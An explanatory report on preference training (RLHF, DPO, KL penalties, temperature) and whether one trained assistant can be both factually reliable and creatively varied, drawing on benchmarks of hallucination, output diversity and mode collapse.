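# Can one set of trained preferences serve both factual and creative uses?

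## How preferences are trained into an assistant, and the question this raises

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained partly on judgements of which answers people prefer. People ask the same assistant for very different things. Some want a correct fact or an honest "I don't know". Others want a poem, a name for a café or an opening line, and would like something they have not read before. Two requests illustrate the difficulty of serving both groups throughout this report: "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" and "Write a metaphor about time."

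Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, use the question about Spanish as an example of a task with one verifiably correct answer. If a hundred people ask it, a good assistant answers Mexico every time, though the wording may vary. Argentina has more land, so a careful assistant adds that it is counting people. On harder questions, where the assistant may be wrong, repetition is a useful sign of whether its answer is right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked a model the same question 100 times and checked whether the share of its most frequent answer matched how often such answers were right. One of their questions is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno, but a model that names him forty times and other people sixty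 times is guessing, and by their standard it should decline to answer.

When the request is for the metaphor, a hundred matching answers are a failure, however good each one is. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes convergence on predictable output as the main way to fail in creative writing. The variety that matters is what Jain and colleagues call functional diversity, the degree to which a user would see the answers as meaningfully different for the task. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which made a nearly identical request famous, lists sample answers that call time a "ceaseless" river and a "relentless" river, which express the same idea. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 answers from fifteen recent models, and a river appears in 80.5% of them, though time was also among the least varied of the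 twelve topics they tried.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Some of an assistant's habits may already be present in the base model; *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the sameness of models' output back to base models.

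Next comes fine-tuning on example answers. People, or now more often other models, write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the base model to predict those answers. The model now replies "Paris". Later assistants built on the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

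Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so the stage after that asks people only for comparisons. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors looked at between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so whatever learns from their choices has to allow for disagreement. The usual device is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores:

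P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1.1 points, the higher-scoring answer wins three times in four. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change the predictions.

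The scores come from a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) averaged over all the pairs.

Reinforcement learning then turns scores into behaviour. The assistant writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody rates anything at this stage. The objective is:

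maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The policy π is the assistant treated as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy generates for them, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The reference model, π_ref, is normally the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own answers, and here over the prompts as well. It is zero when the policy and reference agree exactly. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

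Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text fairly close to what it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto single high-scoring answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, explain the collapse. If only reward counts, a policy that always gives the same top-scoring answer is optimal, even when twenty other answers tie with it. With the penalty, that policy is no longer optimal, and in the exact solution β controls how steeply an answer's probability rises with its score. But raising β too far ties the policy so closely to the reference model that it keeps that model's faults.

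Published values of β are small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 in most of its reinforcement learning runs. At that value, an answer that is ten times more likely under the policy than under the reference model loses about 0.12 points. That is much less than the 1.1-point gap between two answers when three in four raters prefer the higher-scoring one, assuming the scores stay on the Bradley–Terry scale.

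Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], so the policy that best fits the comparisons also maximises the objective above.

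### Temperature and the system prompt

Two settings still affect a model's output after training. One is sampling temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score for every possible token. The temperature is a number, T, that divides those scores before they are converted to probabilities. At T = 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. As T approaches zero, it almost always picks the most likely token, while values above 1 make the probabilities more even. If the only candidates were "river" at 80% and "weaver" at 20%, a temperature of 0.5 would change the split to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 would change it to about 67% and 33%.

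Temperature can be set low for factual questions and high for creative ones, but raising it flattens the odds at every token, including those where only one continuation makes sense. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked a model for random personal profiles and varied the temperature, quality fell sharply and the profiles were still too similar. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the side effects of preference training, calls the setting useless on models that have had such training.

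In this report, "temperature" always means sampling temperature, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* writes as τ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses the same letter for the coefficient of the KL penalty, which it calls a "temperature parameter". That coefficient shapes the policy during training. Sampling temperature is applied to an existing policy, and anyone with access to the setting can change it from one request to the next.

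The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation. Special markers separate it from the user's messages and the assistant's replies, and training teaches the model to treat the three differently. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the developer tells the model that it is "HaikuBot" and must answer everything with exactly one haiku. A user then asks for three romantic haiku to choose from, and the model passes only if it writes just one. This follows from the order of authority in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which puts OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, although developers and users can override many of the defaults.

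In the notation above, a system prompt is part of x. Adding one lengthens the prompt but does not change π or r, so it requires no further training. A system prompt can therefore elicit only the ways of answering that the model can still produce after training.

### What "one set of preferences" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and people who disagree about whether one set of preferences is enough are sometimes using different ones.

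"One set of trained preferences" can mean a single pool of comparisons, like the one used to train InstructGPT. Of the prompts behind those comparisons, 45.6% asked for generated text of some kind, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for brainstorming. The same contractors judged them all, and because they had not written most of the prompts, they had to infer what each user wanted. On this reading, the question is whether judgements about facts and judgements about metaphors can share a dataset without making the standard for either less clear.

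One set of preferences can also mean one reward function, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines as a rule that assigns a number to every pair of prompt and answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this to a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. The comparison is only partly fair, because raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, never between a fact and a metaphor. Since the prompt is an input, one function can in principle favour accuracy for one prompt and a fresh image for another. The two uses do share a scale, on which a gap of 1.1 points means the higher-scoring answer gets three votes in four, whatever the prompt. Variety is a further difficulty, because it is a property of the hundred metaphors taken together and the function scores them one at a time. On this reading, the question is whether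 any such function can reward the right thing in both uses.

It can also mean one set of model weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A policy has a separate distribution for each prompt, and the objective allows it to put nearly all its probability on Mexico for one prompt while spreading it over dozens of images for another. But the same weights produce both distributions, so a change that sharpens one may sharpen the other. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens and by how much.

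An assistant can be single in some of these senses and not in others. InstructGPT, at any given size, was single in all of them, with one pool, one reward model and one network. More recent recipes are mixed. By Lambert's account, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained one set of weights with more than one source of reward. It combined preference reward models for general requests with rewards for correct answers to reasoning problems. The developers of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each trained nine or more specialist models (nine for Kimi K3), one for each domain, and then merged their skills into a single network.

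Conversely, a developer could train two networks against one reward model, with a low β for factual work and a higher one for verse. OpenAI similarly applies one written standard, the Model Spec, to a whole range of models. OpenAI says that one section of the document sets basic standards for both factual accuracy and creativity.

Developers who want both kinds of answer can choose from three remedies, each of which departs from a single standard at a different point. They can keep one trained model and use system prompts to specify which standard applies to the task. They can use separate models for factual and creative work, but then they have to send every request to the right one. Or they can use conditional reward models, which score answers differently during training depending on the kind of request, so that one network can learn to give the same answer about Mexico each time and to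 vary its metaphors about time.

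## What factual and creative requests each ask of an answer

All three remedies require someone to decide what makes a factual answer good and what makes a creative answer good. Each standard includes several qualities, and a model can have one without the others.

### Factual reliability

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about four in five are correct. Abstention means saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be inaccurate. For example, it might give a hundred answers with 20% confidence each and get twenty right. Calibration provides a basis for abstaining, because a model that is equally confident in its good and bad answers cannot identify which ones to withhold.

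*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used 6,000 questions on 42 topics to measure models' knowledge and how well they recognise the gaps in it. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm behind the test, reported in its 2025 announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience*, that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In October 2026 the firm moved to a harder set of 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy.

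Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three main figures for each model: accuracy, "hallucination rate" and net score. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It shows how often a model that lacks the answer gives one anyway. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and its net score is 50. If it had guessed wrongly on those 30, its accuracy would still be 60%, but its hallucination rate would be 100% and its net score 20.

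Leading models differ widely on these figures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, so it guessed on more than half of the 21% it missed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The next lowest, 8%, is from LFM3-1.7B, a model too small to be expected to answer many questions correctly.

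Accuracy and restraint can also improve at different speeds. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the older question set and found a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose only modestly.

A low hallucination rate is only indirect evidence of calibration, because it records whether a model answered, not how confident it was. A model that declined nearly every question at random would have a rate close to zero without being able to tell which questions it could answer correctly, though its low accuracy would reveal this.

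How much guessing is too much depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If only accuracy counts, a guess can never lower the score. Under the net score, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from answering and none from abstaining, so it should answer whenever p is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead of one, it should answer only above 90%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* involves a similar choice, with accuracy making up 10% of the firm's overall index of model ability and the avoidance of hallucination 5%.

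### Creative exploration

A creative answer has quality if it is good of its kind, as when a riddle has a fair solution or a metaphor makes the reader see something. It is original if readers have not come across it, or anything close to it, before. Diversity is how much the answers in a set differ from one another.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a metaphor about time, and it replies that time is a lodger who leaves with the furniture. That person gets a good metaphor that is, as far as they know, new. If the next ninety-nine people who ask get the same one, each may be just as pleased, but only the first answer was original, and the metaphor will soon be as stale as comparing time to a river.

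A hundred answers that compare time to a river, a thief, a healer, an arrow or money are fairly diverse but not original. A hundred strings of random words are original and diverse but useless. *CreativityPrism*, an evaluation of 17 models, supports measuring these qualities separately rather than combining them into a single creativity score. It found that measures of novelty often had weak or negative correlations with its other measures of creativity, and that doing well in one creative domain rarely carried over to another.

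It also matters where variety is wanted. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* distinguishes variety across repeated answers from variety within a single answer, and reports that current models favour variety within a single answer. A model asked for a metaphor may offer five, but give every user the same five. The paper also distinguishes variety across users from variety within one conversation. Different users should get different stories, but a user who has spent an hour on a story with the assistant expects the heroine's name and the agreed style to stay the same.

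### What should vary and what should stay fixed

The right kind of variation depends on the request, even among clearly factual ones. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight categories, each with its own kind of functional diversity. They place the categories on a spectrum from answers a grader can verify to answers nobody can, and whatever is verifiable should stay the same. The last column below applies that principle to their examples. For riddles and gifts, where nothing is verifiable, the column is based on the wording of the request.

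| Category | Example | What should vary | What should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing but the wording | The answer |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Which correct answer the user gets | Its correctness |
| Random generation | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | The number | The range, one to six |
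| Problem with a verifiable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | The result, nine |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. | The approach | Both requirements |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | The facts |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Tone, genre, theme and other creative elements | The form: it has to be a riddle |
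| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The views or perspectives | Relevance to the question |

The rule of thumb that factual answers should agree and creative ones should differ fits only some of these rows. A model that always answered "Spain" to the factual request "Name one Spanish-speaking country" would be correct but rather limited. Two good answers about Newton might differ in focus, with one concentrating on gravity and the other on optics. Answers to the divisor problem can use different methods but should all reach the same result.

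Jain and colleagues checked these distinctions with 22 annotators. They took five prompts from each of seven categories, omitting mathematical problems because the annotators lacked the training. For each prompt they collected three pairs of GPT-4o answers, one from each of three sampling methods, for a total of 105 pairs. Eleven annotators marked each pair "same" or "different" based on whether a user would probably find the answers meaningfully different. The other eleven also saw the category's definition of a meaningful difference, such as different creative elements for a riddle.

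The majority verdicts of the two groups had a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. So people who had never seen the categories judged difference much as the categories define it.

The researchers then compared several automatic measures with the verdicts of the annotators who had worked without the definitions:

| Measure | All pairs | One correct answer | Creative writing |
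|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance (difference in overall meaning) | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Compression (how far repetition shrinks the text) | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| NoveltyBench classifier (a model trained to spot differences) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Three AI judges given the category's definition | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different overall figures of 0.67 for vocabulary, 0.81 for embeddings and 0.93 for the judges. The judges are well ahead on either set of figures, but most of their lead comes from categories with verifiable answers, where a vocabulary measure can count two sentences as different even though both name Mexico. In creative writing the three judges average 0.76, slightly below the 0.79 for embedding distance. People also found those pairs hardest, and matched one another's labels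 only 74% of the time. Each category has fifteen pairs, so a few changed verdicts would move any of these numbers. The judges were also given the correct category, which an assistant in ordinary use is not. The study is good evidence for separating the categories, but weaker evidence that anyone can yet measure diversity in fiction reliably. The team also used the categories to prompt models for more varied answers and, in preliminary experiments, to reward such answers.

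*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* sorts the objectives for judging variation in a model's output into four "normative contexts", each named by a word in the title. In the epistemic context (madness), the aim is correctness, and variation counts as error. In the interactional context (magic), the aim is to be useful and engaging, so variation is welcome as creativity. The societal context (sin) concerns fair representation, and too little variation is a problem because a model whose stories keep returning to the majority group erases everyone else. In the safety context (heaven), consistency is desirable, since a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon should refuse however the user phrases the request.

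One request can fall under several contexts. The paper's example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" The facts about drugs and their interactions should be the same in every answer, and so should the refusal to suggest a dangerous dose. The range of treatments should be wide, from medicines to therapy. Jain and colleagues would have to put this request into one category, probably advice, and would then miss the parts that must not vary. The four contexts handle it better. They identify the conflict between objectives but, as the paper acknowledges, offer no rule for resolving it.

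### Whether creativity and hallucination are the same thing

People who work with language models sometimes say that creativity and hallucination are the same phenomenon, which we praise or blame depending on what we wanted. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* comes close to this view when it treats variation as creativity in one context and hallucination in another. The idea has some appeal, because inventing a character and inventing a court case both involve writing plausible text that no source supports. But if the two were the same, reducing one would always reduce the other, and no single assistant could be good at both factual and creative uses.

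The idea fails in some cases because a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact. For example, a model might always name Argentina as the Spanish-speaking country with the most people. Its answers would never vary and would all be false, but nobody would call the model creative.

Ten people could ask for the name of a Spanish-speaking country and get ten different correct answers, among them Peru, Cuba and Equatorial Guinea. Variation and error are therefore separate properties, and a developer could in principle increase one without the other.

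Invention is harder to separate from error than variation is. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which an obsessive scholar cites a treatise on tides, and the assistant makes up the author, title and year. The invented citation may improve the scene. But if a student asks for an essay on tides and the assistant includes the same citation as a footnote, it has fabricated a source, and the student may suffer for it.

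Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones and applies its honesty standards to the sincere ones. A sincere assertion is a claim that the speaker puts forward as true in their own voice. A performative assertion is one that both sides understand is not such a claim, as in role-play that the user has set up, brainstorming, or an essay arguing an assigned side. Only the student has been misled, because the student's citation is sincere and the novelist's is performative.

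On this account, a hallucination is a false statement that the reader has been given reason to believe. The definition does not involve originality or diversity. The slogan is right that the same capacity for invention can serve both uses, so an assistant needs to distinguish its own claims from the fiction it writes. Which one is called for can change from one message to the next, so if the novelist asks whether the invented treatise exists, the assistant should say that it does not.

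### Requests that ask for both

Many requests mix factual and creative work. A user might ask for a short story set in Lisbon on the day of the 1755 earthquake. The assistant can invent a baker, her quarrel with her brother and their dialogue. It should still date the earthquake to the first of November, unless the user wants an alternative history, because many readers of historical fiction expect the background to be accurate. If the user also asks for an afterword on the real events, the assistant is presenting every sentence in it as true.

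Advertising raises a complication, because the person who asks for the text is not the person who will rely on it. Suppose a company wants an original slogan for headphones with a twenty-hour battery. The company and the assistant both know that advertising copy is a performance, but customers will take the stated battery life as fact. If the assistant writes "thirty hours" because it sounds better, that shared understanding doesn't excuse misleading the buyer. The assistant therefore has to consider everyone who will read a claim when deciding whether it is sincere or performative.

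Research hypotheses mix the two standards even more closely. A scientist who asks for twenty hypotheses expects most to be wrong, and wants them to differ from one another and, if possible, from what colleagues have already tried. But the facts that make each one plausible have to be true, or the scientist could waste months on it. In all three examples, the factual standard applies to particular claims within an answer, and the creative standard applies to the rest.

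Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built CREATE, a benchmark that requires answers to meet both standards at once. They liken the task to generating hypotheses. For each of 931 questions, the model should find as many ways as it can to connect two things, and the connections should be true, specific and unlike one another. One question is how prednisolone, a drug, relates to a substance that acts as a folic acid antagonist. A possible answer is that prednisolone treats ulcerative colitis, as does methotrexate, which is a folic acid antagonist.

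The score, which the researchers call creative utility, combines these demands:

utility = Σ γ^(i−1) · f(uᵢ) · min d(uᵢ, uⱼ), where j runs over the paths already counted

Here f(uᵢ) is the quality of path uᵢ. It is zero if any link in the path is false, and otherwise runs from 1 to 5 according to how specific the weakest link is. A shared stepfather is a specific link, for example, while a shared nationality is vague. The distance d measures how much a path differs from the most similar one already counted, from 0 for a paraphrase to 1 for a completely different idea. The first path has a distance of 1 by definition. The number γ represents the user's patience with long lists. With γ at 0.9, a first path of quality 4 adds 4 points, and a second of the same quality adds 3.6 if it is completely different. Two versions of one connection between George H. W. Bush and Nancy Reagan had a distance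 of only 0.003. A second path of quality 4 at that distance would add about 0.01.

To study the trade-off between utility and truth, Wadhwa and colleagues removed the truth requirement from the quality score and applied it instead as a cutoff, the share of links in a path that must be true for the path to count. With no cutoff, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest utility, followed by GPT-5.5, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b close behind. When every link had to be true, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 did best and the open-weight models did much worse. GPT-5 had lower utility than Sonnet 4.6 before any filtering, but more of what it produced was true.

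A stricter cutoff can only remove paths, so utility was bound to fall, but it fell much further for some models than for others. A model can look inventive because many of the connections it makes do not exist, and a ranking that doesn't account for truth will place it higher for that.

The benchmark probably overstates the conflict because its fact-checker rejects many true links. The checker was gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the models being tested. When the researchers compared its labels with their own on 346 links, it had flagged 94% of the false links as false, but also 23% of the true ones. Only about half the links it flagged were actually false. Many of its mistakes involved obscure people and things, where original connections are most likely to be found.

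Caution has a drawback on this benchmark as well. Wadhwa and colleagues describe Claude as very conservative because it concentrated on what it could verify and so offered fewer connections. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced an average of 2.8 true paths per question at medium effort, against 22.6 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's figure also counts only true paths, so a model with wide knowledge can offer many ideas and still get its facts right. The conflict between accuracy and offering more ideas is sharpest when a model has run out of true connections and must either stop or make something up.

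### Requests that could be either

Sometimes the assistant cannot tell which standard the user has in mind. "Tell me the story of how coffee was discovered" might come from a student who wants history or from a parent who wants a bedtime story. The best-known version, about a goatherd called Kaldi whose goats became lively after eating the berries, is probably a legend. A student who is given an embellished version as history may repeat it in an essay, while a paragraph on the limits of the written record would bore a child at bedtime.

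These mistakes are not equally serious, and a small calculation shows what follows. Suppose that giving an invented fact to someone who wanted the truth costs 9, that giving a dull story to someone who wanted fiction costs 1, and that a correct reading of the request costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the request is factual. The expected costs are:

- treat it as creative: 9p
- treat it as factual: 1 − p

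Treating the request as factual does less harm on average when 1 − p is less than 9p, or when p exceeds 10%. At p = 20%, the average harm is 1.8 for the creative reading and 0.8 for the factual reading. At 5%, the figures are 0.45 and 0.95, so the assistant should tell the story. The threshold is the harm of a dull story divided by the sum of the two harms. The developer of an application for novelists might rate both mistakes at 3, which would move the threshold to 50%.

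The rule minimises the average loss but spreads it unevenly. If 15% of the people who ask about coffee want history, the rule implies that the assistant should treat everyone who asks about coffee as if they did, and the other 85% get a duller answer than they hoped for. A developer who worries mainly about false statements will end up with an assistant that routinely answers ambiguous requests dully, even if the model behind it can write well.

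The assistant could avoid the choice by asking which the user wants. If the interruption counts as a loss of 0.5, asking has the lowest expected loss whenever p lies between about 6% and 50%. The assistant could also tell the Kaldi story with some flair and mention at the end that it is a legend, which would satisfy most students and parents. That works less well for a poem, where a note on the evidence would spoil the effect.

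A request can be ambiguous and still be purely factual. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* gives the example "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" Joe Biden was president until the inauguration on 20 January and Donald Trump was president afterwards, so both answers are correct. An assistant should give both names with their dates, and adding invented material would not help.

The calculation also needs a value for p, which is often hard to estimate from the wording of a request and easier to estimate from its context. For the question about coffee, p should be different in an app for bedtime stories than on a museum's website, and the operator of either can state its purpose in the system prompt.

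## The argument that one model cannot do both

Even if an assistant knew the purpose of every request, it would still have to be capable of both kinds of answer. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no single model can be good at both. Most of their paper is about other limits, such as questions that no computer program can answer. One section deals with creativity and factuality, and concludes that a "do-everything" model will be too conservative for creative work and too error-prone for factual work. Set out as premises, the argument is:

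1. Factual answers need concentrated probability, because only one answer is right.
2. Creative answers need spread, because the model has to try continuations that it considers less likely.
3. One model has one setting for how widely its probability spreads.
4. A model that serves both uses therefore needs a compromise setting, which makes it worse at each.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The claims about concentration and spread are roughly right but need qualifying. The argument fails because it wrongly assumes that a model has only one setting.

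### What facts and stories need from a distribution

Concentrating probability on one answer helps with facts only if that answer is correct. When a model is unsure, it also destroys useful information. Suppose a model names Michio Sugeno in 40 of 100 answers to a question about the Rosenblatt Award. Training that raised this to 99, without teaching the model anything about the award, would remove the warning that it was guessing.

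Creative work needs answers that are both varied and good. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Both sample stories were about a Dr. Amelia. At a sampling temperature of 1.4, one doctor was named Dr. Amari, but the other story contained the word "felded" and fragments of computer code.

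Mohsin and colleagues accept that spreading probability across many continuations does not reduce correctness when many of them are valid, as in creative writing. By their account, then, the harm comes from using the same spread on a factual question.

The paper also presents a more radical argument, that improvisation requires hallucination. On this view, a model confined to its training text would never hallucinate but would never write anything new, so novelty requires departing from that text and risking error. But a model that only repeated its training text would repeat the mistakes in it, and the paper estimates that 2–3% of the factual claims in common web collections are demonstrably false. New sentences can also be true. For example, 196 has nine divisors, as many as a baseball team has fielders, though perhaps nobody has written that before.

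### Whether a model has only one setting

The argument rests partly on sampling temperature. Mohsin and colleagues write that low temperatures produce accurate but repetitive output, while high temperatures produce varied output with more errors. They recommend low temperatures for factual systems and high ones for creative tasks. Because the same model can run at either temperature, the lack of a single configuration that suits every task is a good reason to use two configurations, but not two models.

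They reply that a model may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because many continuations are good, and that models have no explicit mechanism for telling these cases apart, so sampling cannot adapt. This is a real difficulty, but it concerns recognising the kind of request, and the operator or user can often say which kind it is.

The other part of the case is an equation:

A + α · C = κ

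A is a model's accuracy, C its creativity, κ its total capacity and α the weight on creativity. If κ is fixed, any gain in C must lower A. But the paper assumes this relation without deriving it, so its argument for the trade-off is circular. The paper also sets α according to what the task requires, low for medical advice and high for fiction, but what a user values cannot determine how much accuracy a model loses when it becomes more creative.

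Models also differ in κ. The two models that led on *CREATE* with no truth requirement also led under the strictest requirement, so one model can outperform others at both ends of the trade-off.

One model can also learn to adjust its caution on request, though the evidence concerns a trade-off between accuracy and information, not between accuracy and originality. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let users state how factual an answer must be. Models generally have to say less to meet a stricter requirement. Training on synthetic examples made them significantly better at meeting the requirement while keeping their answers informative.

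### The policy that training aims for

Temperature is applied after training. A more basic question is whether preference training itself forces a model to concentrate its output probabilities to the same degree on every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derive an exact solution to the training objective in a few steps.

For a single prompt x, the objective is to maximise:

Σ_y π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

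The reward and the penalty share one sum because both are averages over the policy's own answers. Dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation:

Σ_y π(y | x) · [log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine:

Σ_y π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the expression under π(y | x) summed to one over all answers. In general it sums to some other number, Z(x). Dividing by that number produces a proper distribution:

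π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x)) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself, often written without the constant:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In words, training should multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

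The full objective averages this over all prompts. Each prompt's term depends only on the distribution for that prompt, so a policy that can choose every distribution separately can maximise all the terms at once. The mathematics therefore allows a concentrated distribution for one prompt and a spread-out distribution for another. A similar formula elsewhere in Mohsin and colleagues' paper also gives each prompt its own distribution.

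### A worked example

Suppose the reference model answers a factual question correctly with probability 0.6, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose also that for a creative prompt, it is equally likely to write either of two good stories. Raters slightly prefer the first, which scores 1.0, to the second, which scores 0.8.

At β = 1, the right answer has a weight of 0.6 × e¹, or about 1.63, against 0.4 for a wrong one, so the policy is right 80% of the time. The weights of the two stories differ by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, which gives a split of 55 to 45. At β = 0.1, every score counts ten times as much, so the factors become e¹⁰ for the answers and e² for the stories.

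| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, story scores divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question: right answer | 80% | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| Creative prompt: the two stories | 55% / 45% | 88% / 12% | 55% / 45% |

The first two columns look like the trade-off that Mohsin and colleagues describe. The strong penalty preserves variety but leaves one factual answer in five wrong, while the weak penalty corrects the factual answers but favours one story. The last column has both benefits with one policy and one β. Only the story scores have changed, which doesn't affect the factual question because the reward function takes the prompt as an input.

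Dividing the scores by ten is a crude remedy, though. Suppose there is a third story, as likely as the others under the reference model but so bad that it scores 0. With the original scores and β = 0.1, it appears about four times in 100,000. With the reduced scores it appears 17% of the time, because the division shrinks the gap between good and bad stories as well as the gap between the two good ones. A better remedy would even out the good stories' scores while keeping the bad story's score far below them.

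The example is also mild compared with actual training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses a β of 0.05. At that value, if the reference model gives two answers equal probability and raters prefer one of them three to one, the best policy produces the preferred answer 3²⁰ times as often as the other, or about 3.5 billion times as often.

### Why the objective can specify collapse

Researchers often treat the loss of variety as a fault in the training process, such as too little exploration. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the objective may ask for it. Even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation, the best policy can put nearly everything on one answer. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers under π*, from which Z(x) drops out:

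log[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

The last term explains one way collapse can happen. When β is low, small differences in score become enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than an otherwise equal one is more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But it proves only that every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability after training. That probability could still be as low as one in 10⁴³, in which case no user would ever see the answer.

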